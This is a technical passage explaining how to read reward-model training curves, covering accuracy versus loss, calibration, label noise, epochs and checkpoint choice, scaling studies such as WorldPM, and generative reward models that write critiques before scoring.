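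Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, however small the difference. It is noisy when batches are small. If the true accuracy is 70%, the measured accuracy is typically off by about 11 percentage points for a batch of 16 pairs and about 1.4 for a batch of 1,024. Cohere used batches of 1,024 in its first stage and 16 in its second, so the second curve would look much rougher even if the model were just as good. Averaging over many batches makes the trend visible.

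The mean gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses grows as the model learns to separate them. A few easy pairs with gaps of 6 points can raise the mean while most gaps stay near zero, so a histogram of the gaps is more informative.

The mean score can drift without affecting the loss. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes one such drift as reward inflation. Towards the end of an epoch (one full pass over the training data), the scores rose noticeably and the training loss fell, but the gap between chosen and rejected responses hardly changed. The rise in scores can't explain the fall in loss, but the loss can fall at a constant mean gap if the gaps become more even. For example, gaps of +3 and −1 have a mean loss of 0.68, while two gaps of +1 have a mean loss of 0.31. *Secrets of RLHF* takes the unchanged gap as a sign that the model was not getting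 much better, though validation accuracy is a more direct check.

The spread of the scores, usually measured by their standard deviation, reflects both differences between answers to the same prompt and arbitrary differences in score level between prompts. Extreme scores often come from broken inputs, such as empty responses.

The gradient is a vector containing the slope of the loss with respect to each weight in the network, and the gradient norm is the length of that vector. The norm measures how strongly a batch would change the weights before the learning rate scales the update. No particular value is correct, but the norm should stay above zero because contested and wrongly labelled pairs keep producing gradients that conflict with those from other pairs. If the norm and the training loss both fall to nearly zero, the model fits every label, including the wrong ones. An isolated spike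 can come from a pair that the model confidently ranks against its label, and reading the two responses may show that the label is a mistake.

### When the loss rises and accuracy does not

Accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap, while the loss also depends on its size, so the two curves can move apart. Suppose a model ranks 70% of the validation pairs correctly, and every gap has the same size *g*, positive for the correct pairs and negative for the others. With *a* as the accuracy, the mean loss is

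mean loss = log(1 + e^−g) + (1 − a) × g

As *g* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second keeps rising, by 0.3 for every additional point.

| Size of the gaps | Accuracy | Predicted probability | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 70% | 70% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 70% | 73% | 0.61 |
| 1.8 | 70% | 86% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 70% | 95% | 0.95 |
| 5 | 70% | 99% | 1.51 |

The model ranks 70% of the pairs correctly in every row, yet with gaps of 1.8 its loss is as high as an untrained model's. A rising validation loss may therefore mean only that the grader has become more confident about the same picks, not that it has become worse at picking the better response.

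The loss can also improve while accuracy falls. If one badly misjudged pair moves from a gap of −4 to −1, its loss drops from 4.02 to 1.31. If two close pairs also move from +0.1 to −0.1, each adds 0.1 to the total loss. The total is still lower, but the model now ranks two more pairs wrongly.

### Calibration and temperature

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people agree with it. Across all the pairs where it gives one response an 80% chance of being preferred, people should choose that response about 80% of the time. To check this, a developer groups the validation pairs by predicted probability and compares each group's average prediction with the share of pairs the model ranked correctly. The model with gaps of 3 in the table predicts 95% but is right 70% of the time, so it is overconfident.

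Temperature scaling is a simple repair. After training, the developer divides all scores by a constant T, the temperature, chosen to minimize the loss on validation pairs. For the model with gaps of 3, the best T is about 3.5, which shrinks the gaps to 0.85 and lowers the loss from 0.95 to 0.61. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the order of the scores, so accuracy and best-of-N results stay the same.

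Dividing the scores by a temperature of 3.5 may affect reinforcement learning. Developers often subtract a penalty from the score when the policy moves away from its starting point, and the division makes this penalty 3.5 times as strong relative to the scores. Some versions of GRPO divide the scores for each prompt by their spread, which cancels the temperature.

Temperature scaling divides every score by the same constant, so it can't correct a model that is overconfident about essays and underconfident about code, or one that has strong preferences among equally good answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests for the second problem with 102 prompts that have several correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A grader does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, by a margin wider than the range among the correct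 answers. If "red" scores 2.0, "green" 1.5 and "brown" 0.2, the correct answers are 0.5 apart and the lower of them is 1.3 above the wrong one, so the grader passes. Temperature scaling would divide both distances by the same number and leave the result unchanged.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good result on this test. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter V2 model, based on Llama 3.1, had the highest average over the six parts of the benchmark, 84.1, and scored 81.2 on the prompts with several answers. A 70-billion-parameter model that Malik and colleagues trained averaged 76.1 but scored 88.3 on those prompts.

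### The limit set by label noise

Validation accuracy levels off well below 100% on most human preference data, and the labels are part of the reason. Suppose that each label has a 75% chance of naming the better response. A perfect grader would then match only 75% of the labels, and no grader could expect to match more of them on new pairs. The loss has a limit too. It is lowest when the model predicts 75% for every pair, with a gap of 1.1:

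lowest loss = −(0.75 log 0.75 + 0.25 log 0.25) = 0.56

If training accuracy reaches 90% on such data, the model has memorised individual labels. Nothing in the texts indicates which labels are wrong, so the extra 15 points won't carry over to new pairs.

The figure of 0.56 applies when the noise is spread evenly across pairs. Suppose instead that half the pairs have an obvious winner and always get the correct label, while the other half are so close that the label is a coin toss. The labels still match the better response 75% of the time, but a model that can tell the two kinds of pair apart can reach a loss of 0.35. A validation loss of 0.45 would then be unremarkable, although it would be impossible if the noise were even.

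Label noise also makes a grader look worse than it is. If a grader picks the better response in 90% of pairs and the labels are right in 75%, the two agree in 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of pairs, assuming their mistakes are independent. But if annotators consistently overrate long answers, the model can learn to do the same, and its accuracy on the labels may exceed 75% without any memorisation.

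Developers can estimate the limit from how often annotators agree. If two independent annotators each pick the better response with probability *q*, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². The experts who agreed on 79.4% of Chatbot Arena comparisons would each have a *q* of about 0.88, so a perfect grader could match about 88% of one expert's labels. A grader's limit is therefore higher than the rate at which people agree with one another. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a reward model that approached the accuracy of a single human, so it still had room to improve.

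The same accuracy can mean different things on different datasets. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models from the same 7-billion-parameter language model on three kinds of data. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 61.5% for human judgements of answers to general questions, 70% for votes on Stack Exchange, and 80% for synthetic dialogues, where the writing model was given different instructions for the better and worse responses. Cleaner labels could explain some of the difference. The baseline also varies, since always choosing the longer response would have been right in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs, respectively. The first model was only 5.8 percentage points more accurate than that rule, so by this measure it had learned rather little.

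### Accuracy curves from a study of driving scenes

*ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that works on images rather than text, judging the vehicles in computer-generated driving videos. The team made the preference pairs without annotators. The video generator relies on guide images, and the vehicles look worse when it gets fewer of them, so the team generated each scene three times, with a guide for every frame, every second frame and every fourth frame. Each pair shows the same vehicle in the same frame from two of these versions, and the picture from the version with more guides counts as better. The team also distorted the pictures, always distorting the worse one more strongly.

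The team trained a pointwise grader and a pairwise one and plotted their accuracy on the training and test sets. The pointwise grader reached 91% on the test set. The pairwise grader reached 95%, and its curve was steadier. Both are far above the 61.5% to 80% that Singhal and colleagues obtained. But the procedure itself determines which picture is better, so few labels should be wrong, and the limit on accuracy is close to 100%.

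The pointwise grader also shows why accuracy and loss curves should be read together. Its last layer limits every score to between 0 and 1, so the gap between two scores can't exceed 1. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore can't give a probability above 73%, and the loss on a correctly ranked pair can't fall below 0.31. At 91% accuracy, the mean loss on the test set must be at least 0.35. The model is underconfident, since it never predicts more than 73% but is right 91% of the time. A temperature below 1 would correct this by widening the gaps. Someone who saw only the loss might conclude instead that the model had stopped learning too early.

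The restricted range also complicates the comparison with the pairwise grader, whose output has no such limit. Zhang and colleagues attribute the pairwise grader's higher accuracy to receiving both pictures together, but the different output layers may have contributed. In their reinforcement learning, a video wins a comparison only if the predicted probability exceeds 85%, a threshold the pointwise grader could never reach because of its restricted range.

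### What happens in a second epoch

During the first epoch, the training loss is almost as good a guide as the validation loss, because the software calculates the loss on each batch before the model has trained on those pairs. *Secrets of RLHF* shows the two curves moving almost in step through the first epoch on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. In later epochs, results on the training set kept improving, while those on the test set stopped improving and got slightly worse. From the second epoch on, the training loss partly reflects memorization, and it often drops abruptly when the pairs start to repeat.

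*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why fitting the training data completely can do harm. The scores that minimise the training loss converge to the true ones with unlimited comparisons of every kind, but they can produce a very large loss on new comparisons when the data is limited and uneven. Suppose annotators compare A and B thousands of times but compare C with A only once, and C wins. The training loss is lowest when C's score is infinitely far above A's. If people would choose C only 60% of the time, each point added to the gap eventually adds 0.4 to the expected loss on new comparisons of the two. Most preference datasets are closer to the limited case, because annotators usually compare each pair of responses only a few times. The argument assumes that each response's score can be set separately. A reward model can't do this, but a network large enough to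 memorise its training pairs comes close.

Many developers therefore stop after one epoch. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model for one epoch, with a learning rate of 0.000002 and 256 pairs per batch, and found that longer schedules gave worse results. *RLBFF* (2025) also limits its Bradley-Terry models to one epoch of HelpSteer3-Preference, citing earlier work on overfitting rather than a test of its own.

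Training for more than one epoch does not always reduce accuracy. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models until accuracy on held-out pairs stopped rising, which usually took one or two epochs. In a separate analysis they continued to five epochs, and accuracy still did not fall significantly. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models and found that more than one epoch can help, contrary to the usual advice.

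The score gaps that Singhal and colleagues recorded help to explain why their models did not collapse over five epochs. They tracked the gap for every training pair from the second epoch to the fifth, and most gaps stayed near zero and changed little. A model that had memorised the labels would have had large positive gaps on nearly all pairs. Cohere, in contrast, attributed the collapse it saw to heavy memorisation. Collapse may depend on how much a model memorises rather than how many epochs it trains for.

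Several differences between the recipes could affect memorisation:

- **Trainable weights.** Singhal and colleagues appear to have trained their reward models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. This leaves less room to store individual labels. Zhang and colleagues went further and trained only a small network on top of a fixed image model, and they could train the pairwise version for 15 epochs.
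- **Amount of data.** Singhal and colleagues had between 18,000 and 100,000 training pairs, and a single epoch may not have been enough to learn what these contain. Cohere had about 4 million samples in its first stage, so a second pass had less to add.
- **Learning rate.** A high rate makes each repetition count for more. It can't be the whole explanation, because Singhal and colleagues used 0.00001, five times the rate in *Nemotron-Cascade*.
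- **Repeated responses.** If annotators rank nine responses to one prompt, the ranking gives 36 pairs, and each response occurs in eight of them. One epoch then shows the model every response eight times. Putting all the responses to a prompt into the same update, as Meta did for Llama 3, avoids spreading these repetitions over the run.

These explanations are conjectures, because the recipes differ in several respects at once and Cohere published no curves of its collapse. The results also depend on what each group measured. Singhal and colleagues report accuracy, which can hold steady while a model becomes overconfident. The small gaps make overconfidence unlikely for most of their pairs, but the model did make some large errors, and in the great majority of these it had confidently preferred the longer response.

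### Choosing a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights. Training produces many of them, and the last is not always the best. The following procedure uses the curves to choose one.

1. **Split the data by prompt.** If pairs from the same prompt end up in both training and validation data, memorisation can improve the validation results too. Several annotators per validation pair are worth the cost. If each picks the better response 75% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three does so 84% of the time, which makes differences between checkpoints easier to see.

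2. **Begin with one epoch and a few learning rates.** The recipe in *RLBFF* tries 0.000001, 0.000002 and 0.000003, and saves a checkpoint every 50 updates.

3. **Calculate the validation loss before and after temperature scaling.** If the loss has risen but temperature scaling brings it back down, the model has mainly become overconfident, and the temperature corrects that. If the scaled loss has risen as well, the scores have become less informative about which response people prefer.

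4. **Take the checkpoint with the lowest scaled loss, unless the difference is too small to matter.** Accuracy is a useful second check, but small differences in it mean little. Suppose two checkpoints disagree on 100 of 2,000 validation pairs, and one is right on 55 of these and the other on 45. The first is half a percentage point more accurate, which could easily be chance. The earlier checkpoint is then the safer choice, because it has had less opportunity to memorise.

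5. **Try a second epoch only if the validation loss is still falling at the end of the first.** This should be a separate run. Many recipes, including Cohere's, lower the learning rate gradually over the planned length of training. Halfway through a two-epoch run, the rate is still high, so that checkpoint will often be worse than the end of a proper one-epoch run. Comparing the two halves of the longer run would make the second epoch look better than it is.

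6. **Test the chosen checkpoint on new pairs.** The best of 30 checkpoints owes part of its lead to luck on the validation set. The test pairs should include responses from the policy that the grader will score. Even then, the most accurate grader may not be the best one to train against. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that validation loss did not predict which small reward models would withstand optimisation, and in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best policies. If the budget allows, a developer can keep two or three good checkpoints and compare them in short reinforcement learning runs, with people judging the results.

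## How the curves change with more data and larger models

Researchers can estimate how much a larger model or more labels are likely to help by training reward models of several sizes on increasing amounts of data. OpenAI did this in 2020 for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, with seven reward models that judged summaries of Reddit posts. The models ranged from 160 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Validation accuracy rose by about 1.1 percentage points each time the data doubled and about 1.8 points each time the model's size doubled. Over the full ranges tested, that adds up to about 3 points from three doublings of the data and about 11 points from just over six doublings of model size.

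The training and validation labels in that study came from the same project and were made to the same standard. A grader for chatbots often learns from one kind of label and then has to predict another. In that case, more data may improve some results and leave others unchanged.

### Fifteen million pairs of forum answers

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen group and Fudan University, extended the range to 15 million preference pairs and models with 72 billion parameters. The team built the pairs from StackExchange answers, scoring each answer by its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one if the questioner had accepted it.

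The team chose StackExchange after training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The StackExchange version agreed with 62.8% of Chatbot Arena votes, compared with 60.2% for Quora and 55.1% for Reddit. Training on pairs from the mathematics board alone gave 62.9%, so the topic of the training data seems to matter little. The gap in forum votes within each pair didn't affect agreement with Arena votes, but it did affect RewardBench scores. Training on pairs only one or two votes apart gave 79.9%, while wider gaps gave 84% to 86%.

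For the main runs, the team trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on all the pairs for one epoch, using the Bradley-Terry loss. Each update used about 10,000 pairs. The learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run reasonably approximates the result of a shorter run.

The team preferred large batches because results kept improving up to 40,000 pairs per update. But every run in that comparison had 256 updates, so the run with the largest batches also used 16 times as much data as the run with the smallest. Either the batch size or the extra data could explain the improvement.

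### Three kinds of test

Wang and colleagues measured the loss on 12 test sets from outside StackExchange, which they sorted into three kinds.

| Kind of test | Basis of the label | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws (3 sets) | One response contains an inserted error, or reads well but is off-topic or incomplete | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Verifiable answers (6 sets) | A known answer or a program that checks the response | Fails to generalise on any set | Falls weakly on two sets, rises on harder ones | Falls on all six |
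| Subjective preferences (3 sets) | Arena votes, trained annotators or GPT-4 | Flat or rising | Flat or rising | Flat or rising |

On the planted flaws, the loss fell as a power law, which has the form

loss = a × N^(−b)

where N is the number of training pairs and *a* and *b* are constants. Every doubling of the data then multiplies the loss by the same factor. If one doubling lowers it by 5%, three doublings lower it by 14%. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line. When *b* is this small, a power law looks much like a loss that drops by a fixed amount per doubling, which is how the paper describes the training loss.

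The planted-flaw tests partly measure whether a grader can ignore length. In one set, the rejected responses contain factual errors. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on HelpSteer2 was right on 52% of this set, and on 78% after a statistical correction for length and formatting. A grader can therefore do better on this test just by relying less on length. Wang and colleagues found that the main trends persisted after the correction, so the graders also seem to have become better at spotting the flaws.

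On the verifiable answers, only the 72-billion-parameter model improved consistently. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on one coding set and on an instruction-following test, but its loss rose on another coding set and on difficult science questions. Wang and colleagues call this emergence, meaning an ability that appears only above a certain size. They tested only three sizes, with a tenfold gap between the upper two, so the results can't show whether the ability appears suddenly or gradually.

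A fourth group of tests, on safety, doesn't fit the three patterns. On one of these tests, the loss fell for the smallest model, levelled off for the middle one and rose for the largest. Results from a similar test, split by type of prompt, suggest why. The models got better at judging responses to harmful requests and then levelled off. Later in training, they got worse on requests that only sound harmful, where they increasingly favoured cautious responses.

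### Length first, content later

To see what the models learned first, Wang and colleagues split held-out StackExchange pairs by whether the chosen answer was longer or shorter than the rejected one. Accuracy on pairs with a longer chosen answer was about 82% very early in training and stayed there. On pairs with a shorter chosen answer, it started at 57% and rose slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training pairs.

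A model that had only stopped rewarding length would have gained accuracy on the second group and lost it on the first. Since accuracy on the first group held steady, the models must also have learned something about content that made up for the weaker length preference. This fits the Bradley-Terry loss, which gives the most weight to pairs the model still gets wrong.

Longer answers do win more often on StackExchange, so some correlation between score and length is justified. To find out whether the models overdid it, the team used the phi coefficient, which measures how strongly two yes-or-no variables go together. For length and preference, it is

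φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here *a* counts the pairs in which Response 1 is longer and preferred, *b* those in which Response 1 is longer but Response 2 is preferred, *c* those in which Response 2 is longer but Response 1 is preferred, and *d* those in which Response 2 is longer and preferred. The coefficient is 0 if length and preference are unrelated and 1 if the longer response is always preferred.

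Suppose that people prefer the longer answer in 600 of 1,000 pairs, with the order of the answers balanced. Then *a* and *d* are 300, *b* and *c* are 200, and φ is 0.20. A model with the early accuracies of 82% and 57% would pick the longer answer in 82% of the 600 pairs where people prefer it and in 43% of the other 400, or 664 in all. Its φ is 0.33, so it favors longer answers more than people do. If its accuracy on the other 400 pairs rose to 73% while its accuracy on the 600 stayed at 82%, its φ would fall to 0.20, the same as for people.

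In the actual runs, φ for the models' predictions tended to fall with more data and with larger models, both for length and for the amount of Markdown formatting. It stayed above the value for the human votes, so although the models became less dependent on length, they still overused it relative to their training labels.

A reward model can have preferences before it trains on its first comparison. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on two language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The two groups gave different scores to words about agency (such as achievement and control) and communion (such as care and relationships). The gap was widest at the start of training and narrowed over the first four checkpoints. It was smaller in final models trained on more comparisons, up to 106,000, and the source of the comparisons had little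 effect. Some reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training also included a term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its bias as well.

### Why the subjective curves stay flat

One explanation for the subjective results is a conflict over style. If Arena voters like long, formatted answers and the grader gradually stops rewarding them, its loss on Arena votes can rise even as its judgement of content improves. Wang and colleagues tested this with style control, which predicts each label from the score gap and the differences in style together:

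R = α × score gap + β₁ × length + β₂ × lists + β₃ × headings + β₄ × bold text

Before a final normalisation, each style term is the difference between the two responses' values, such as their token counts, divided by the sum of those values. For 300 tokens against 100, it is 0.5. Fitting then sets α and the four β values to minimise R's Bradley-Terry loss on the test labels. If voters favour length more than the grader's scores do, β₁ makes up the difference, and the remaining loss reflects how well the grader judges everything else.

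Style control substantially lowered the loss on Arena votes and on GPT-4's labels. Its effect grew with data and model size, as the explanation predicts. The 7-billion-parameter model and the largest model, with 72 billion, performed almost the same without style control, but the largest did better with it, except on GPT-4's labels, where it did slightly worse.

More training data still brought no improvement, and Wang and colleagues call this an open question. Style can't fully explain it, because the curve on HelpSteer2 was also flat and the correction barely changed the results there. General overconfidence can't explain the corrected curves either, because the factor α rescales all the gaps, as temperature scaling does.

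The Arena votes are not too noisy for a grader to do better than the 7-billion-parameter models that Wang and colleagues trained on up to 2 million StackExchange pairs. Those models matched about 63% of the votes, while Skywork's 8-billion-parameter V2 model, which Liu and colleagues trained on filtered preference pairs from many sources, matched 70.6%. The StackExchange models were more likely held back because forum voters and Arena voters want somewhat different things, and style is only the part of this difference that is easy to measure.

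Wang and colleagues also used successive checkpoints to pick the best of 256 responses from a small chat model. The chosen responses got shorter as training continued. On Arena Hard, where a language model judges the answers and is instructed to value concise ones, results improved until about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose judge gets no such instruction, the 72-billion-parameter reward model did best after only 0.6 million pairs. Whether further training appears to help can therefore depend on the judge's instructions.

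### The sudden drop at 12.6 million pairs

After about 12.6 million pairs, the training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model dropped suddenly. The gradient norm spiked at the same time and quickly returned to normal. Wang and colleagues call this "a moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had learned a more general way to represent preferences.

The drop was observed once, in one run, and the interpretation is untested. A test would compare checkpoints from just before and just after the drop on new kinds of pairs, or repeat the run with the data in a different order. If the drop moved with certain pairs in the reordered run, its cause would be something in the data, such as a stretch of unusually easy examples. The paper compares checkpoints from 10 and 15 million pairs after further training, but the later one was trained on 5 million more pairs, so any difference could come from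 the extra data. Only a quarter of a doubling remained in the run after the drop, too little to show whether it changed the long-term trend.

### Fine-tuning on preference data

Training on forum votes may still help a model learn other preferences. Wang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on three preference datasets, starting either from WorldPM or from the same language model without the forum training. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy WorldPM added, after style control. The averages cover 18 reward-model tests.

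| Fine-tuning data | Average gain, 7B | Average gain, 72B | Gain on Arena votes, 7B | Gain on Arena votes, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 2.6 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The paper reports relative gains, which look larger than gains in percentage points. For example, the 72-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 improved by 8.5 points on a coding test, from 60.8% to 69.3%, which the paper lists as a gain of 14%. With 800,000 pairs, the score on the same test rose by only 1.3 points, and the score on a mathematics test fell by 1.6 points.

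Training on forum data (WorldPM) helped most when other labels were scarce, but it didn't replace those labels. The 72-billion-parameter model agreed with 66.7% of Arena votes when trained with WorldPM and 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, and with 68.1% when trained on 800,000 pairs without WorldPM.

The gains on Arena votes are notable because the curve for these votes was flat with forum training alone. The model had apparently learned things that help predict the votes, but needed other labels to learn how much weight to give each. Much of the benefit was present after 5 million forum pairs. With further forum training, results on verifiable answers improved most steadily, while subjective results fluctuated.

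The team also used two 72-billion-parameter graders, one based on WorldPM, to train a 32-billion-parameter language model with GRPO. With the WorldPM grader, the model scored higher than with the other grader on an in-house coding test (64.5 against 56.6) and on creative writing (78.1 against 73.5). The gain on open questions was smaller (71.4 against 70.3). These tests follow the method of Arena Hard, so the scores reflect a language model's judgement.

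### Better labels or more of them

The Skywork V2 models do show a steady gain on subjective preferences as size increases. Liu and colleagues report agreement with Arena votes for four versions built on Qwen3:

| Parameters | Agreement with Arena votes |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 65.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 67.6% |
| 4 billion | 69.5% |
| 8 billion | 70.6% |

This is about 1.4 points per doubling, close to the 1.8 points for summaries in 2020. It shows that scale can help reward models judge subjective preferences when the labels suit the test. It doesn't directly contradict WorldPM, because the series ends at about the size where the WorldPM curves became hard to tell apart. Liu and colleagues credit their results to both careful curation and the amount of data.

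*PaTaRM* (2025) reports that its scalar model scored lower on RewardBench than an earlier Skywork model, and attributes the gap to its smaller training set. The two models also have different base models and were trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training set size.

Wang and colleagues removed StackExchange pairs whose votes contradicted an existing reward model and found little improvement. Models trained only on the contradicting pairs agreed with about 38% of Arena votes, so reversing their choices would have given about 62% agreement, nearly as much as for models trained on the retained pairs. They concluded that such a filter replaces people's preferences with those of the reward model, and argued for keeping the contradicting pairs. But Arena voters are people too, and they mostly disagreed with the models trained on the removed votes. Many of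 those votes were therefore plausibly poor guides to quality, even if removing them helped little.

Clean labels can produce very regular curves. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, trained graders to recognise whether two responses came from the same language model, a task where the correct answer is always known. Performance on this task followed a power law in the amount of computation, but the task is different from predicting what people like. After fine-tuning on human rankings, their 7-billion-parameter grader beat the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM by an average of 5.8 points on preference tests. However, it judges a response against a reference response, which an ordinary pointwise grader doesn't have.

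Two studies from autumn 2026 use a large grader's judgments as their standard. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. A square-root-logarithmic curve fitted the results well across model sizes and levels of label noise. Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the data grew only through adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000. The same large model supplied the labels and the final scores, which rules out the conflict between standards that may have held back WorldPM.

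Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used pairwise generative judges to train a 4-billion-parameter policy to write stories. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, rated the results on an Elo scale. With judges that gave only a verdict, the policy's best rating rose from 1,488 for a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1,549 for 8 billion and 1,719 for 14 billion, so making the judge larger than the policy still helped. With judges that reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter judge produced a slightly better policy than the 14-billion one, at 1,507 against 1,451. These ratings measure agreement with one trained judge from the same model family. No people rated the stories, and when a different language model compared stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge, its verdicts were too evenly split to confirm the difference.

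## Reward models that write a judgement before the score

The developer of a generative reward model has to decide what the model should write, how to train it to write that, and how to turn the text into a score.

### Four output formats

The table shows four common formats, with invented outputs for response B to the condolence prompt, the six-sentence note that suggests a new puppy.

| Format | What the model produces | Score |
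|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "No" | Probability of 0.15 for "Yes" and 0.85 for "No" | 0.15 |
| Label token | Probabilities of 0.6 for "1", 0.3 for "2" and 0.1 for "3" | 0.1, or 1.5 on average |
| Critique, then number | "The tone is kind, but the note is three times too long, and the puppy is tactless." | 3.5 out of 10 |
| Criteria, critique, then number | "The note should have two sentences, express sympathy and offer no advice", followed by a critique on each point | 3.5 out of 10 |

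*Generative Verifiers* (2024) used the first format to check solutions to mathematics problems. The prompt ends with a question such as "Is the answer correct?", and the score is the probability that the next token is "Yes". The model doesn't have to write anything, and the score can be any value between 0 and 1.

A label token allows more than two grades. The score can be the probability of the best label or the average of the labels weighted by their probabilities. The average retains more information. For example, a response with probabilities of 0.9 for "1" and 0.1 for "3" would have the same probability of the best label as B, but its average would be 1.2 instead of B's 1.5.

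The third format adds a written critique and usually a rubric. Song and colleagues' prompt for IRPM lists six things to check: instruction following, relevance, accuracy, completeness, clarity and safety. It also describes five bands on a scale from 0.0 to 10.0. A score from 6 to 8, for example, means a good response with minor flaws, and any harmful content limits the score to 1. In one published example, the model gives an answer to a physics question 2.0. The critique points out that the answer multiplies the speed of light by the frequency instead of dividing, and names two different options as correct.

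In the fourth format, which Hu and colleagues use in *CE-RM*, the model writes its criteria before it sees the response, so it can't tailor them to that response. A developer can also generate the criteria once per prompt and apply them to every response, so that no response is held to stricter criteria than another.

### Learning the label

The first two formats use ordinary language-model training, except that only one token counts toward the loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. If the correct label for B is "No" and the model gives it a probability of 0.85, the loss is 0.16.

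These labels have to describe single responses. That is easy in mathematics, because a program can check the final answer. Comparisons suit a pairwise judge better, because the label, "A" or "B", is the output the judge should give.

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained such judges from Llama 3.1 8B on 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. Before this training, the model picked the response labelled as better in 52.3% of held-out pairs when it had to answer at once, and in 67.8% when it could reason first. Training on the label token alone raised accuracy to 73–74%, about the same as a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data.

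### Learning to write the critique

Training on critiques requires example critiques. They can come from annotators, a stronger model or the model itself. The loss then covers every token of the critique as well as the verdict:

loss = −log P(critique) − log P(verdict given the critique)

The verdict may add only one token to a 200-token critique, so most of the training concerns the critique's wording. Mahan and colleagues compared several ways to choose the critiques. All the judges in the table compare two responses, and those that write critiques take a majority vote over 32 samples.

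| Training | UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| None; the model reasons and then picks | 67.8% | 77.8% |
| Labels only, without critiques | 73–74% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4's critiques with the correct verdict | 62.6% | 70.5% |
| Its own critiques with the correct verdict | 67.4% | 77.1% |
| Its own correct critiques against its own wrong ones | 73.9% | 81.9% |

Training the judge to imitate GPT-4 made it worse than leaving it untrained. Two further rounds of training on its own critiques reversed the loss, raising its score to 71.7% and then 78.3%. But when the first critiques came from Llama 3.1 70B, later rounds lowered its RewardBench score from 77.1% to 63.4%.

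The fourth row follows the Self-Taught Reasoner method (STaR). The model writes critiques, and the developer keeps those whose verdict matches the human label and trains the model on them. This had almost no effect, probably in part because the model could already write such critiques. The filter is also weak, because with only two possible verdicts, a poor critique reaches the correct one half the time. If a model judges half the pairs correctly and guesses on the rest, a third of the critiques that pass the filter have the correct verdict by luck.

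The method in the last row also uses the critiques that the filter would discard. For the same pair of responses, the developer matches a critique whose verdict was correct with one whose verdict was wrong. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the correct critique more likely relative to the wrong one. This method gave the best result on RewardBench, whose pairs came from other sources.

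Written reasoning seems to help most when the test differs from the training data. On held-out pairs from UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic, Bradley-Terry models scored about 94% and the DPO judge scored 90.2%. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance, while the label-only judge scored 70.8% and the DPO judge scored 87.2%.

Mahan and colleagues also showed a model the correct verdict before it wrote each critique. A judge trained on these critiques matched the DPO judge on UltraFeedback but did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. They suggest that the judge learned to imitate a style of reasoning unlike its own, and that this failed on unfamiliar tasks. The critiques may also have taught the judge to justify a verdict rather than reach one, because they were written to defend a known answer.

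Filtering is harder for a pointwise grader because a preference label can show that "A is better" is wrong, but not that a score of 7 is wrong. The developer has to score both responses and check whether the chosen one scores higher, so a critique can pass or fail because of the other response's score.

### Learning from responses without labels

In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained a pairwise judge in two stages. In the first, the model learns to write two different responses to a prompt, which requires no preference labels. The training pairs had labels, but Wang and colleagues left them out of this stage to simulate unlabelled data. In the second, the model reads a prompt with two responses and learns to output "A" or "B".

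The second stage uses label smoothing, with a target of 0.9 for the correct label and 0.1 for the other. Let *g* be the logit of the correct label minus that of the other label. (A logit is the raw value that the output layer gives a token before converting it into a probability.) The loss is then

loss = −0.9 log sigmoid(g) − 0.1 log sigmoid(−g) = −log sigmoid(g) + 0.1g

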